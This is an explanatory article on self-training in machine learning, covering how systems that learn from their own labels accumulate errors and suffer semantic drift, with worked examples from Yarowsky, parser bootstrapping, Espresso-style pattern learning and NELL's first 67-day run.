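# Self-reinforcing error in AI systems that train on their own beliefs

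## How a system comes to train on its own beliefs

In self-training, a machine learning system produces part of its own training data. People supply a small set of correct examples. The system learns from them, labels new material, and then learns from its own labels as though people had written them. Since the 1990s, researchers have used the method to tell apart the meanings of a word, work out the grammar of sentences, read handwritten digits and, with the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), collect facts from the web. In this literature, a "belief" is a statement that the system has accepted and now uses as true, with no implication that the system has a mind.

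The method takes few resources and often works. But the training data treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so the next version of the system can learn from them. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, a set of lecture notes on NELL, Joubarne (2010) warns that "mistakes lead to learning additional mistakes."

### The loop

Most versions of self-training go through the same four steps:

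1. Learn from a few examples that people have labelled.
2. Label new material with the resulting model.
3. Select the labels to keep, usually those with the highest scores.
4. Retrain on the original examples plus the kept labels, then go back to labelling.

Researchers call the human-given examples seeds. When the loop starts from a handful of seeds and adds the system's best guesses each round, they call it bootstrapping. Promotion is the point in the select step when a guess becomes a belief.

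*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes one program in enough detail to trace individual labels through it. The program had to decide whether each of 7,538 uses of the word "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. It started with two seed words. The 82 examples with "life" near "plant" were labeled as living, and the 106 with "manufacturing" nearby were labeled as factory. The other 98% initially had no label.

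One unlabelled sentence contained the words "thousands of plant and animal species". It contained neither seed word, but several seed sentences mention "plant and animal life", so the program had learned to treat "animal" as a clue for the living sense of "plant". In the first round, that clue was enough to label the sentence correctly. In the second round, the sentence was part of the training data, so its other words, including "species", also counted as evidence. The score of "plant species" as a clue for the living sense rose from 3.52 after training on the seeds to 9.02 by the end of the run.

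Another sentence contained the phrase "protected by plant parts", and the program labelled this use of "plant" as factory. Yarowsky does not record which clue caused the error, though "parts" also appears in text about car factories. If the label had gone unchecked into the second round, the surrounding words would have become evidence for the factory sense, and the program could then have mislabelled other sentences about the parts of plants. But the program also compared labels within each document, because writers rarely use one word in two senses in the same document (for "plant" this held 99.8% of the time). Three other uses in this document already had the living label, so the program changed the fourth to match, and the next round trained on the corrected label.

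A promoted sentence went back to the unlabelled pool if later evidence pushed its label's probability below the threshold. Yarowsky judged the process mostly self-correcting, but noted that a strong clue could become entrenched for the wrong sense. Over twelve words, the program averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. With the same seeds but no document check, it averaged 94.8%.

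### Why people use it, and what happened in parsing

Training a system on its own beliefs is attractive because labeling data by hand takes a lot of work, while unlabeled data is plentiful. Parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, is an example. A parser learns from sentences that people have diagrammed by hand, and Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, called making such a collection "a Herculean task". McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, had about 40,000 diagrammed sentences from the Wall Street Journal and about 24 million sentences of raw news text, 600 times as many.

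Researchers usually grade parsers by F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are true, so a parser that marks 50 phrases and gets 45 right has 90% precision. Recall is the share of the phrases present that the parser finds. A parser with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F-score of about 84.7%.

Charniak ran his parser on 30 million words of newspaper text, treated its output as correct and retrained the parser. The average of precision and recall rose from 86.95% to 87.45%, and he credited about 0.4 points of this to self-training. *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2008), which he co-wrote, omitted this small gain and said the retrained parser had not improved on the original.

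Steedman, Osborne and colleagues reported a clearer failure in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets* (2003). They first trained a parser on 500 hand-parsed sentences. In each round it parsed 30 new ones, kept the 20 to which it gave the highest probability, and retrained. Its F-score on unseen text went from 74.4 to 74.3, and a second parser of a different design got worse. When each parser trained on the other's output instead, a method called co-training, the first parser reached 76.9. That improvement levelled off after about 80 rounds and then began to shrink, probably because of errors in the added parses. It was also smaller than the gain from more hand-parsed data, since the same parser scored 78.6 with 1,000 hand-parsed sentences before any bootstrapping.

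Three years later, McClosky and colleagues succeeded with a two-stage system. A parser proposed 50 candidate analyses of each sentence, and a reranker, a separate model with about 1.3 million features, picked the best one. They ran both stages over 1.75 million sentences from the Los Angeles Times, added the chosen analyses to the hand-labelled data (which they weighted five times as heavily) and retrained the parser. The parser's F-score rose from 89.7 to 91.0. With the reranker, the score rose from 91.3 to 92.1, the best result on that test at the time.

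This experiment and the unsuccessful 2003 attempt differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to explain why only this one worked, but McClosky and colleagues ran a useful control. They retrained the parser without the reranker, using the analyses of the news text that the parser itself rated highest, and its score on a development set fell from 90.3 to about 90.0. Retraining on the analyses the reranker selected raised the score to about 91.0, so the gain depended on using the reranker to make the selection.

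McClosky and colleagues tested in 2008 whether a parser must reach a certain accuracy before it can teach itself, and concluded that it does not have to. A parser trained on a tenth of the hand-labelled data scored 85.8, and training on its own labels, without a reranker, raised its score to 87.7. The stronger parser trained on all the data gained nothing from the same method. The researchers had no full explanation, but they found that the reranker helped more when it used features the parser could not easily capture. This suggests that a selector adds most where it differs from the model it is selecting for.

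### Confidence, and how to judge it

The select step nearly always relies on confidence, a number that measures how strongly the system favours its answer. It may be a probability computed inside the model, a percentage the model writes in its output, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. For example, if eight out of ten attempts agree, the confidence is 80%.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits by treating its most probable answer for each unlabelled image as the correct label. This pseudo-label discards the probability the network gave that answer. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "3" and 0.3 for "8", the pseudo-label is "3", and training treats it like a "3" that a person had confirmed. With 600 hand-labelled digits and a large unlabelled pool, this method cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

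Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A system that gets only 60 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a system's two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and its two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5.

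A system's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration is nearly perfect, but the select step can't use its confidence to choose which answers to keep, because the confidence is the same for all of them.

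Temperature is a single positive number that adjusts a model's confidence in all its predictions. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes dividing the model's raw scores by this number before converting them to probabilities. If two options have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2, and 98% at temperature 0.5. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so this rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

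### Four different outcomes

Self-training can go wrong in at least four ways, and a made-up example helps to separate them. A program has accepted 100 names as cities. Of these, 95 are cities, the program's average confidence is 95%, and the names come from 40 countries.

| Outcome | What happens next | Share true | Average confidence | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated error | The program adds "Bavaria" and learns nothing from it | 94% | 95% | 40 |
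| Semantic drift | It adds 100 provinces, with low confidence in them | 48% | 48% | 60 |
| Confidence inflation | It keeps the same names and raises its scores | 95% | 99% | 40 |
| Loss of variety | A retrained version produces 100 names from a few countries | 95% | 95% | 3 |

Yarowsky's mislabelled sentence was an isolated error because the program corrected it before anything else depended on it. An error that stays in the data permanently is also isolated if no later label depends on it.

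Semantic drift is the gradual movement of a category away from the meaning of its seeds. Sun and Grishman (2010), in *Semi-supervised Semantic Pattern Discovery with Guidance from Unsupervised Pattern Clusters*, describe a program that looks for people located in places, starting from phrases such as "visited". It finds the pair Clinton and Arkansas. But "governor of" links the same two names, so the program may accept that phrase as another sign of location and start collecting governors. Drift can happen even when confidence is accurate, as in the table, because most such programs, Sun and Grishman point out, promote a fixed number of top-ranked candidates in each round. When good candidates run out, these programs promote doubtful ones, however low their scores.

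A system's confidence can inflate without any new mistakes. In the example above, halving the temperature raises the system's confidence from 88% to 98% without changing any of its answers. This can also happen without anyone adjusting the temperature. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in neural networks grew even as they made fewer classification errors.

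Rising confidence does not prove that a system is overconfident. After self-training, the parser built by McClosky and colleagues rated its top analysis of a typical sentence roughly 18,000 times as probable as its fiftieth, up from about 4,000 times. They considered the extra confidence deserved because the parser had also become more accurate. That is reasonable, but they did not measure calibration, so confidence may have risen more than the gain in accuracy warranted.

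The select step can reduce variety even when every label it keeps is correct. Steedman and colleagues ranked parses by raw probability, which penalises long sentences, so keeping the top 20 out of 30 skews the training data towards short ones. Lowering the temperature can also reduce variety. In a program that always gives its top answer, this only inflates confidence, but a program that draws its answers at random from the probabilities will also produce its rarer answers less often.

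The distinction matters because a single measurement will not catch all four. Someone who checked only precision would notice the drift in the table but miss the inflated scores and the narrowed list.

### The loop in language models

Self-training has returned with large language models in three main forms. In training on synthetic text, a model's output is added to the training data of that model or a later one. Model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over several generations, can occur in this setting. In self-reward, a model is trained to raise a score based on its own votes, confidence or judgements. In self-critique, a model assesses its own answer in writing, and the model or its developers use the assessment to revise the answer or train the model further.

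## How one wrong belief leads to others: semantic drift

Semantic drift is easiest to follow in pattern bootstrapping, a method for collecting lists of names from text. The program starts with seed names, finds phrases that tend to surround them, uses those phrases to find more names, and then uses the new names to find more phrases.

### From seeds to patterns and back

Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, printed the first five rounds of one run. The program had to list the locations in 1,500 news articles about terrorism, mainly from Latin America. It began with ten seeds, among them "Nicaragua", "city" and "town". Before the loop started, it turned the context of every noun phrase in the articles into a pattern with a slot, such as "headquartered in X". Each round then had three steps:

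1. Score every pattern by the known locations that appear in its slot.
2. Accept the highest-scoring pattern that is not yet in use.
3. Add everything that appears in its slot to the list of locations.

Each pattern's score was R × log₂F, where F is the number of different known locations the pattern finds and R is their share of everything it finds. "Headquartered in X" found four phrases, three of which counted as known locations, so it scored 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19. Riloff and Jones chose a formula that favours patterns that find many locations over patterns that find little else. They wanted to keep patterns like "kidnapped in X", which finds many places but also many dates.

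The trouble came in round five, when the program accepted the pattern "shot in X". Five of the twelve phrases in the pattern's slot counted as known locations, including Soyapango, which the program itself had added two rounds earlier. The program then added the rest. Some were places, such as Jauja, but others were "head", "back" and "air". Riloff and Jones write that "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary", and in this case any pattern that found body parts would score higher in round six.

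They added a second loop around the first, which kept only the five most reliable new terms from each run, discarded the rest and started again. The lists therefore grew slowly, to at most 250 terms after fifty restarts, and the second loop delayed drift but did not stop it. On a set of corporate web pages, 78% of the program's list of companies was right after ten restarts and 46% after fifty. The later additions were less accurate than the 46% total suggests, since only nine of the 43 entries added in the last ten restarts were companies. The list of locations from the same pages was still 76% right after fifty restarts, so the speed of drift depends a good deal on the category.

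*Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which each step looks more reasonable than choosing the pattern "shot in X". The task is to collect the names of tourist sites, starting from "Geneva" and "Bali". Many web pages offer photos of these places, so the program learns the patterns "photos" and "pictures". Those words also appear with almost anything else that people photograph, so later rounds bring in frequent names such as "Britney Spears". Researchers in this field use the term "generic" for patterns that fit the category but also fit much else.

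Drift can also start from a belief that is true. *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction* (2018), by Li, He and colleagues, describes a program that has already learned that a chicken is an animal. It reads a sentence about "food from animals such as pork, beef, and chicken", which is ambiguous to the program because the list could give examples of food or of animals. Since it knows that chickens are animals, it picks "animals" and wrongly learns that pork and beef are animals too.

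Li and colleagues measured precision in a run that drew 90.5 million distinct pairs, such as "chicken, animal", from 326 million web sentences. Precision fell from above 90% in the first round to below 50% after five. Drift's share of the errors rose from no more than 30% in the first round, when typos and badly parsed sentences were common, to more than 80% several rounds later.

### Why the seeds stop mattering

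Komachi and colleagues worked out where this loop ends if left unchecked. They started from Espresso, a bootstrapping program that Pantel and Pennacchiotti published in 2006, and removed its rules for discarding weak candidates. The stripped-down version scores a pattern highly if it occurs with high-scoring terms, and a term highly if it occurs with high-scoring patterns.

Let M be a table of numbers with one row for each pattern and one column for each term. Each entry measures how strongly that pattern and that term occur together. Let i₀ be the list of starting scores, with 1 for each seed and 0 for every other term. A round consists of two multiplications:

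- pattern scores: p = M i
- new term scores: i = Mᵀ p

Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The program also rescales the scores each time to stop them growing, which leaves the ranking alone. Putting the two steps together, one round multiplies the term scores by A = MᵀM, and n rounds give

iₙ = Aⁿ i₀.

Each entry of A measures how strongly two terms are linked through the patterns they share.

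An eigenvector of A is a list of scores v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Because A is symmetric, any starting scores are a sum of eigenvectors, i₀ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, with the largest eigenvalue first. After n rounds this sum has become

Aⁿ i₀ = c₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + c₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + …

If we divide by λ₁ⁿ, the first part stays fixed at c₁v₁, while the others shrink at least as fast as (λ₂/λ₁)ⁿ. As n grows, the ranking comes to depend only on v₁, the principal eigenvector. The seeds affect c₁, but c₁ multiplies every score equally, so it cannot change the ranking.

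An invented example with three terms and two patterns shows the effect:

| | Geneva | Bali | Britney Spears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hotels in" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "photos of" | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With Geneva as the only seed, the patterns score 2 and 1. Passing those scores back to the terms gives Geneva and Bali 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 each, and Britney Spears 1×4 = 4. The next table continues the calculation and repeats it with Britney Spears as the seed. Scores are in the order Geneva, Bali, Britney Spears, and each ratio is the Spears score divided by the Geneva score.

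| Round | Seed: Geneva | Ratio | Seed: Britney Spears | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 0.80 | 4, 4, 16 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 66, 66, 104 | 1.58 | 104, 104, 288 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 1,076, 1,076, 2,192 | 2.04 | 2,192, 2,192, 5,440 | 2.48 |
| Limit | | 2.35 | | 2.35 |

With Geneva as the seed, the ranking is still sensible after one round, but Britney Spears leads after two. Her final score is about 2.35 times that of the two places. Both seeds lead to the same final scores. The two largest eigenvalues here are about 19.4 and 6.6, so the seed's remaining influence shrinks to roughly a third with each round.

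Mathematicians call this process power iteration. Roth (2024) gives a short proof in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing*. It requires one eigenvalue to be larger in absolute value than all the others, and the starting scores to contain some of its eigenvector. Both conditions hold here if M has no negative entries and chains of shared patterns connect all the terms. If the terms fell into separate groups with no pattern in common, a seed could not affect scores outside its own group, but in practice one generic pattern is enough to join two groups. Roth uses the same result to explain why graph neural networks, which repeatedly mix information between linked items, can make the items harder to tell apart as layers are added.

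Komachi and colleagues point out that v₁ gives the same ranking that HITS, Jon Kleinberg's method for ranking linked web pages, would produce from the same table. HITS was already known to suffer from topic drift, in which pages on the dominant topic come first whatever the user searched for. Language models may have a similar fault. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated self-training as a process that, under certain assumptions, amplifies a model's initial biases.

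The loop will converge on a good list if the best-connected terms happen to belong to the category the user wants, although the user has no control over the result. The derivation therefore does not prove that a list must go wrong.

### Filtering and stopping early

Real programs discard weak candidates in each round, which the algebra above leaves out. To test how much discarding helps, Komachi and colleagues used 394 sentences containing the word "bank", in which people had labelled the word's sense. The most common sense in these sentences was the bank of a river. For each test sentence, the program took that sentence as its only seed, ranked the others, and predicted the sense that most of the top-ranked training sentences had. A program that has drifted completely predicts the same sense for every test sentence, because its ranking no longer depends on the seed.

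The unfiltered program reached that state after nine rounds. The filtered version kept only the 100 best sentences and 20 best patterns in the first round, then allowed 100 more sentences and one more pattern per round. Its results improved until the seventh round and then declined. The table gives the percentage of cases each method labelled correctly, for "bank" and for all nouns in the same benchmark. The two kernels, explained below, are ways of keeping weight on the seeds.

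| Method | "Bank", river sense | "Bank", other senses | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest sense | 100.0 | 0.0 | 54.5 |
| No filter, run to the end | 100.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| Filter, run to the end | 100.0 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Filter, stopped after round seven | 94.4 | 67.4 | 66.5 |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Regularised Laplacian kernel | 92.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 |

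Filtering recovered some of the rarer senses of "bank", but across all nouns it added less than three points and left the program worse than a fixed guess. The unfiltered program can do worse than that guess because its weighting of patterns does not always make the most common sense the best connected one. Most of the improvement came from stopping early. The "bank" test is small, though. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 89 river sentences and 43 others, in which case the gap between 67.4% and 62.8% would be only two sentences. The comparison across all nouns is better evidence, and the last three methods score nearly the same on it.

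Early stopping saves computation, but it is hard to know when to stop. Komachi and colleagues picked round seven because it gave the best results, so 66.5% is an upper bound on the filtered program's performance. Someone with no labelled answers would have to guess when to stop, and the best round differs between tasks.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) offers a theory of why there should be a best round, based on linear regression with more input variables than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns only from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs, and loses some of the noise its predecessor had learned, which helps, but also some of the signal.

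The balance between removing noise and losing signal depends on how strongly the inputs vary in the direction that carries the signal. Suppose they vary 25 times as much in that direction as in any other, and there are twice as many variables as examples. By Wu and colleagues' formulas, the error inherited from the noisy labels halves every round, while the signal keeps 25/26 of its strength. The early rounds therefore remove much more noise than signal. But after ten rounds of retraining, only about 65% of the signal is left, and little noise remains to be removed. Total error therefore falls and then rises. Weaker signals disappear sooner than strong ones.

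Wu and colleagues also give a way to estimate the best stopping round from the data, which Komachi's program lacked. They prove that it works for this kind of regression, but it may not work for lists of names. Too much self-training shrinks the signal towards zero in their model, whereas it fills a bootstrapped list with entries of another kind.

### Keeping weight on the seeds

The loop forgets its seeds because it keeps only the scores from the latest round. The von Neumann kernel adds up the scores from all rounds and gives the later ones less weight:

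K = A + βA² + β²A³ + …

The user chooses β between zero and 1/λ₁ (at 1/λ₁ the sum becomes infinite). Terms that share a pattern with a seed count in full, while those the program can reach only through other terms count for less, by a factor of β for every extra round. When β is close to zero, the ranking depends almost entirely on direct links to the seeds, and as β approaches 1/λ₁, the ranking approaches the one that the endless loop would give.

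In the invented example, 1/λ₁ is about 0.052. With Geneva as the seed and β at 0.01, Geneva and Bali each score 5.8 and Britney Spears scores 5.3, so the two places stay ahead of her however many rounds the sum includes. With β at 0.05, Geneva and Bali each score 90 and Britney Spears scores 200.

The kernel removes the need to choose a stopping round, a filter size and several other settings, but someone must still choose β, and Komachi and colleagues found that results changed drastically with its value. Their other method, the regularised Laplacian, was much less sensitive to β. It replaces A in the sum with A − D, where D holds each term's total links to all terms, so a term that gets its links from generic patterns loses weight. With this method, Bali ranks above Britney Spears in the invented example at every value of β. On the real data, results were stable for β from 0.001 to 1,000.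 Komachi and colleagues did not test either kernel on collecting names, where they thought drift was more severe.

Other programs protect the early evidence more directly. McIntosh and Curran, in *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition* (2008), noticed that as a list grows, general patterns push the precise early ones out of the top few. Their program, WMEB, keeps every accepted pattern in a permanent pool with equal weight, so bad patterns stay along with good ones. *UltraWiki* (2024) applies a similar idea to a language model that extends lists of names. After the first round, each prompt contains two example names from the original seeds and, for variety, one from the names found so far.

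### How much depends on the seeds

The seeds make a large difference over the number of rounds that people actually run, but none if the loop runs for long enough. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, measured this with WMEB and an older program called Basilisk. Both programs filled ten biomedical categories, such as antibodies, diseases and tumours, with terms from 16 million medical abstracts. A term was a single word, and a pattern was the two words on either side of it. Each category started with five seeds and gained five terms per round for 200 rounds, with the categories competing for terms. Two experts judged the results.

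The researchers compared their hand-picked seeds with ten sets drawn at random from terms that the experts had already judged correct. Across the random sets, average precision over the first 100 terms ranged from 79.3% to 93.5% for WMEB and from 58.3% to 78.8% for Basilisk. How well a set worked for one program was almost no help in predicting how well it would work for the other. Comparing two programs on a single set of seeds, which was the usual practice, could therefore favour either one.

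McIntosh and Curran's results are mixed, though they conclude that random seeds often beat the experts' choices. Basilisk did better with the hand-picked seeds than with any of the ten random sets. WMEB did slightly better with the hand-picked seeds than with the average random set, but random seeds drawn from terms that only WMEB had found gave it a higher average. Over terms 401 to 600 in the list, WMEB reached 82.3% with the hand-picked seeds and at most 74.5% with random ones. Good seeds may matter most in the later rounds, when drift has had time to build.

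Seeds are bad mostly because they are ambiguous. Vyas and Pantel, in *Semi-Automatic Entity Set Refinement* (2009), found that most errors in expanded lists were systematic and often came from seeds with more than one meaning. Adding seeds has mixed effects. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (2007), found that it raised accuracy significantly for common nouns. *MESED* (2023), which tested newer models, reports that extra seeds improved the first 10 or 20 results but made longer lists worse, because they widened the model's range of possible categories.

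The eigenvector result suggests another way to choose seeds. Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues (2011), in *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping*, reasoned that if drift always leads to the same terms, a user can compute those terms in advance. Any that belong to the wanted category make good seeds, and the program should refuse to add any that don't. On nine ambiguous nouns, seeds chosen this way raised mean average precision, which rewards a ranking for putting right answers near the top, from 68.4% to 74.2%, though they made results worse for one noun, "degree". Banning the terms helped much less, raising precision from 23.2% to 24.3% on the nouns' second most common senses. The method requires one extra run and a person to check the top of the ranking. If the terms there are outside the wanted category, the user still has to find seeds by hand.

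### Voting, and checking new terms against old ones

Even with good seeds, WMEB drifted. Its precision was 90.3% over the first 200 terms and 62.0% over terms 801 to 1,000. McIntosh and Curran tried two remedies, with these results for average precision:

| WMEB with | Terms 1–200 | Terms 401–600 | Terms 801–1,000 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked seeds only | 90.3 | 82.3 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
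| Bagging, seeds known to be correct | 95.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Bagging, seeds from its own list | 92.9 | 80.7 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Similarity filter after the run | 90.2 | 82.3 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Similarity filter inside the loop | 90.5 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 82.8 |

Bagging means running a program many times on different samples and combining the results by vote. The researchers ran WMEB 50 times with different seeds and ranked terms by how many runs had found them. In one version, they drew the seeds from about 2,100 terms that experts had checked, which requires the work the method is meant to save. In the other, they drew them from the top 500 terms of WMEB's own first list, favoring the highest-ranked. This version took 51 runs instead of one but needed no extra labels, and it recovered ten points over the last 200 terms.

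Basilisk's precision over 1,000 terms fell from 66.7% to 62.3% when bagging used samples of its own early terms as seeds. With seeds known to be correct, bagging had raised precision to 78.2%. Basilisk's early terms were less accurate than WMEB's, so its samples contained more errors, and voting could not make up for them.

The similarity filter is designed to detect when a list starts to drift. For each candidate term, it computes how similar the candidate's typical contexts are to those of the first 100 terms on the list, and divides this by the same measure for the latest five. A low ratio means that the candidate resembles the latest terms more than the first ones. The program rejected candidates with a ratio below 0.2, which were over five times as similar to the latest terms as to the first.

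Running the filter inside the loop raised precision over the last 200 terms from 62.0% to 79.3%. For mutations, one of the worst categories, precision rose from 33% to 92%. The same filter had almost no effect when the researchers applied it to the finished list. It removed many wrong terms, but other wrong terms moved up to replace them, because the patterns that produced them had been active throughout.

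The filter requires a similarity score for every candidate and relies on the first 100 terms being mostly right. McIntosh and Curran found the 0.2 threshold by trial, and higher values made the lists much shorter. The largest gains come from a single set of seeds. With ten random seed sets, the filter still helped, but the average gain over terms 401 to 600 was 6.3 points, and McIntosh and Curran report no figures for later terms.

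### Undoing the consequences

All these methods try to keep wrong terms out. Li and colleagues accepted that some will get in, and tried to remove them and everything that followed from them. They trained a classifier to find "drifting points", their term for beliefs that lead to errors in other beliefs. If a drifting point is false, such as "New York is a country", the program deletes it and withdraws whatever it extracted because of it. If the belief is true but ambiguous, as with "chicken", the program keeps it and rereads each sentence it used the belief to interpret. A withdrawn belief may have supported others, so the process repeats until there is nothing left to withdraw.

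On a hand-labelled sample from 20 categories, this removed 91% of the wrong entries and 6% of the right ones, and precision rose from 43% to 89%. Two methods that only dropped low-ranked entries removed at most 65% of the wrong ones and over 30% of the right ones. Li and colleagues attribute most drift to a small number of drifting points, but the number does not seem small, since they labelled 5,979 wrong entries in those categories and 2,290 false drifting points.

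The main drawback of this approach is that the program must record which beliefs led it to accept each new one. The approach also requires extra computation. Cleaning took about 20 hours on ten servers, compared with seven hours for the original extraction.

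## NELL: a program that read the web with its own beliefs

Li and colleagues could undo a mistake because their program had recorded which beliefs led to which. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, also recorded the evidence for each belief, but in its first months it never retracted one. Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL on 12 January 2010, according to his 2017 slides, *Never Ending Language Learning*. By 2017 it had completed more than 1,000 rounds, and people had checked samples of its output along the way.

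The team gave NELL two daily tasks, extracting more facts from the web and learning to read better than the day before. Better reading would let it return to the previous day's pages and extract more facts with fewer mistakes. In early 2010 the facts NELL added became steadily less accurate, but its reading ability gradually improved in tests over the following six years.

### What NELL started with, and how it read

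Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) described the first version of NELL in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each predicate (a category or relation) came with 10 to 15 seeds. Each category also came with five ready-made text patterns, and each relation with five false examples.

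The researchers also specified for NELL which categories contain others (every athlete is a person), which exclude each other (no athlete is a city), and what kinds of things each relation connects. NELL had 2 billion sentences from 500 million web pages to read, and it could also search the live web.

Four modules did the reading and learning, each from a different kind of evidence:

| Module | Evidence it used | Something it learned |
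|---|---|---|
| Pattern learner (CPL) | The words around a name in a sentence | "cup of aromatic X" suggests a beverage |
| List reader (CSEAL) | Lists and tables on web pages | One photographer's menu of pictures lists birds |
| Word-form classifier (CMC) | The name itself: its words, capitals, beginnings and endings | A name whose last word is "peak" is probably a mountain |
| Rule learner (RL) | Relations already in the knowledge base | An athlete in the NBA plays basketball (probability 0.95) |

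The modules shared one knowledge base, which held both candidates and beliefs. Each pass through the cycle, which the team called an iteration, took about a day:

1. **Propose.** The modules read the web using what they had learned so far, and proposed candidates, each with a probability and a summary of the evidence.
2. **Promote.** A program called the Knowledge Integrator turned the best-supported candidates into beliefs.
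3. **Retrain.** The modules learned again from the enlarged set of beliefs.

The rule learner ran only once every ten iterations, and a person looked through its rules before NELL used them. The review took a few minutes and was almost the only human input during the run. People approved 92% of the rules. One rejected rule would have given New York as the location of any blog run by a media company.

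### The promotion rule

The Knowledge Integrator promoted a candidate if a single module gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several modules proposed it with lower probabilities. For the pattern learner and the list reader, that probability depended only on how many patterns had found the candidate. The integrator rejected a candidate for a category if it already belonged to an incompatible one, and rejected relations between the wrong kinds of things. It could promote up to 250 candidates per predicate in each iteration, though it rarely reached that limit.

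In this version, NELL never removed a belief once it had been promoted, so every mistaken belief it promoted became a permanent training example. If NELL had put a name in the wrong category, the integrator also would not add it to the right one when the two categories were mutually exclusive.

Carlson and colleagues compare the cycle to expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to them. Expectation-maximisation re-estimates every label in each round, so an early guess can change when the model improves. NELL could not do this in full because its roughly 20 million noun phrases form about 10¹⁴ pairs. It considered only a small, growing set of candidates, and in 2010 it never re-estimated the ones it had promoted.

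The researchers were the first to break the rule against withdrawing beliefs. By October 2010 they were regularly reviewing NELL's output and deleting some of it. Later versions of NELL could also withdraw beliefs on their own. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Never-Ending Learning* (2018) that the modules came to propose deletions as well as additions, and the integrator adjusted its confidence in each belief accordingly. A name could lose its place in a category and regain it a week later. NELL still had no automatic way to reassess some beliefs, and around iteration 1,018 the developers deleted a large batch of these that no longer had any evidence behind them.

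### The 67-day run

In 67 days, NELL completed 66 iterations and promoted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about categories and 5% about relations. It promoted almost 10,000 in the first iteration and a few thousand in each one after that. To measure precision, Carlson and colleagues divided the run into thirds and drew 100 beliefs at random from those promoted in each. Several people judged the samples and discussed any disagreements.

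| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Precision in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |
| All | 242,453 | 74% (weighted average) |

With samples of 100, each figure could be off by several points (about ten either way for the 57%). The fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be chance, but the step from 71% to 57% is near the smallest difference that samples of this size can detect. On these estimates, about 64,000 of the beliefs were false, and NELL had promoted roughly half of those in the last third.

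The judges were fairly generous. They accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, and accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable. They rejected "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group, and rejected San Diego as a place where Southwest Airlines has offices because the airline had no corporate office there.

The average conceals large differences between predicates. Carlson and colleagues chose seven categories and seven relations at random, from those with at least ten promoted beliefs, and sampled up to 25 beliefs from each third. These are eight of the fourteen:

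| Predicate | Precision by third (%) | Beliefs promoted by third |
|---|---|---|
| recordLabel | 100, 100, 100 | 1,384, 890, 748 |
| athletePlaysForTeam | 100, 100, 100 | 113, 304, 39 |
| vertebrate | 100, 100, 96 | 1,196, 1,362, 714 |
| magazine | 96, 68, 80 | 1,235, 788, 664 |
| city | 92, 80, 96 | 4,311, 3,362, 1,002 |
| teamWonTrophy | 88, 72, 44 | 119, 104, 174 |
| productType | 28, 44, 20 | 35, 156, 195 |
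| cardGame | 40, 20, 0 | 584, 552, 2,472 |

The productType relation was supposed to record what kind of thing a product is. NELL instead linked products to loosely related words, such as "Microsoft Office" to "PC". The type check could not stop this, because the researchers had allowed the second item in each pair to be of any type. The relation was already failing in the first third, so its low precision suggests a poor definition more than drift.

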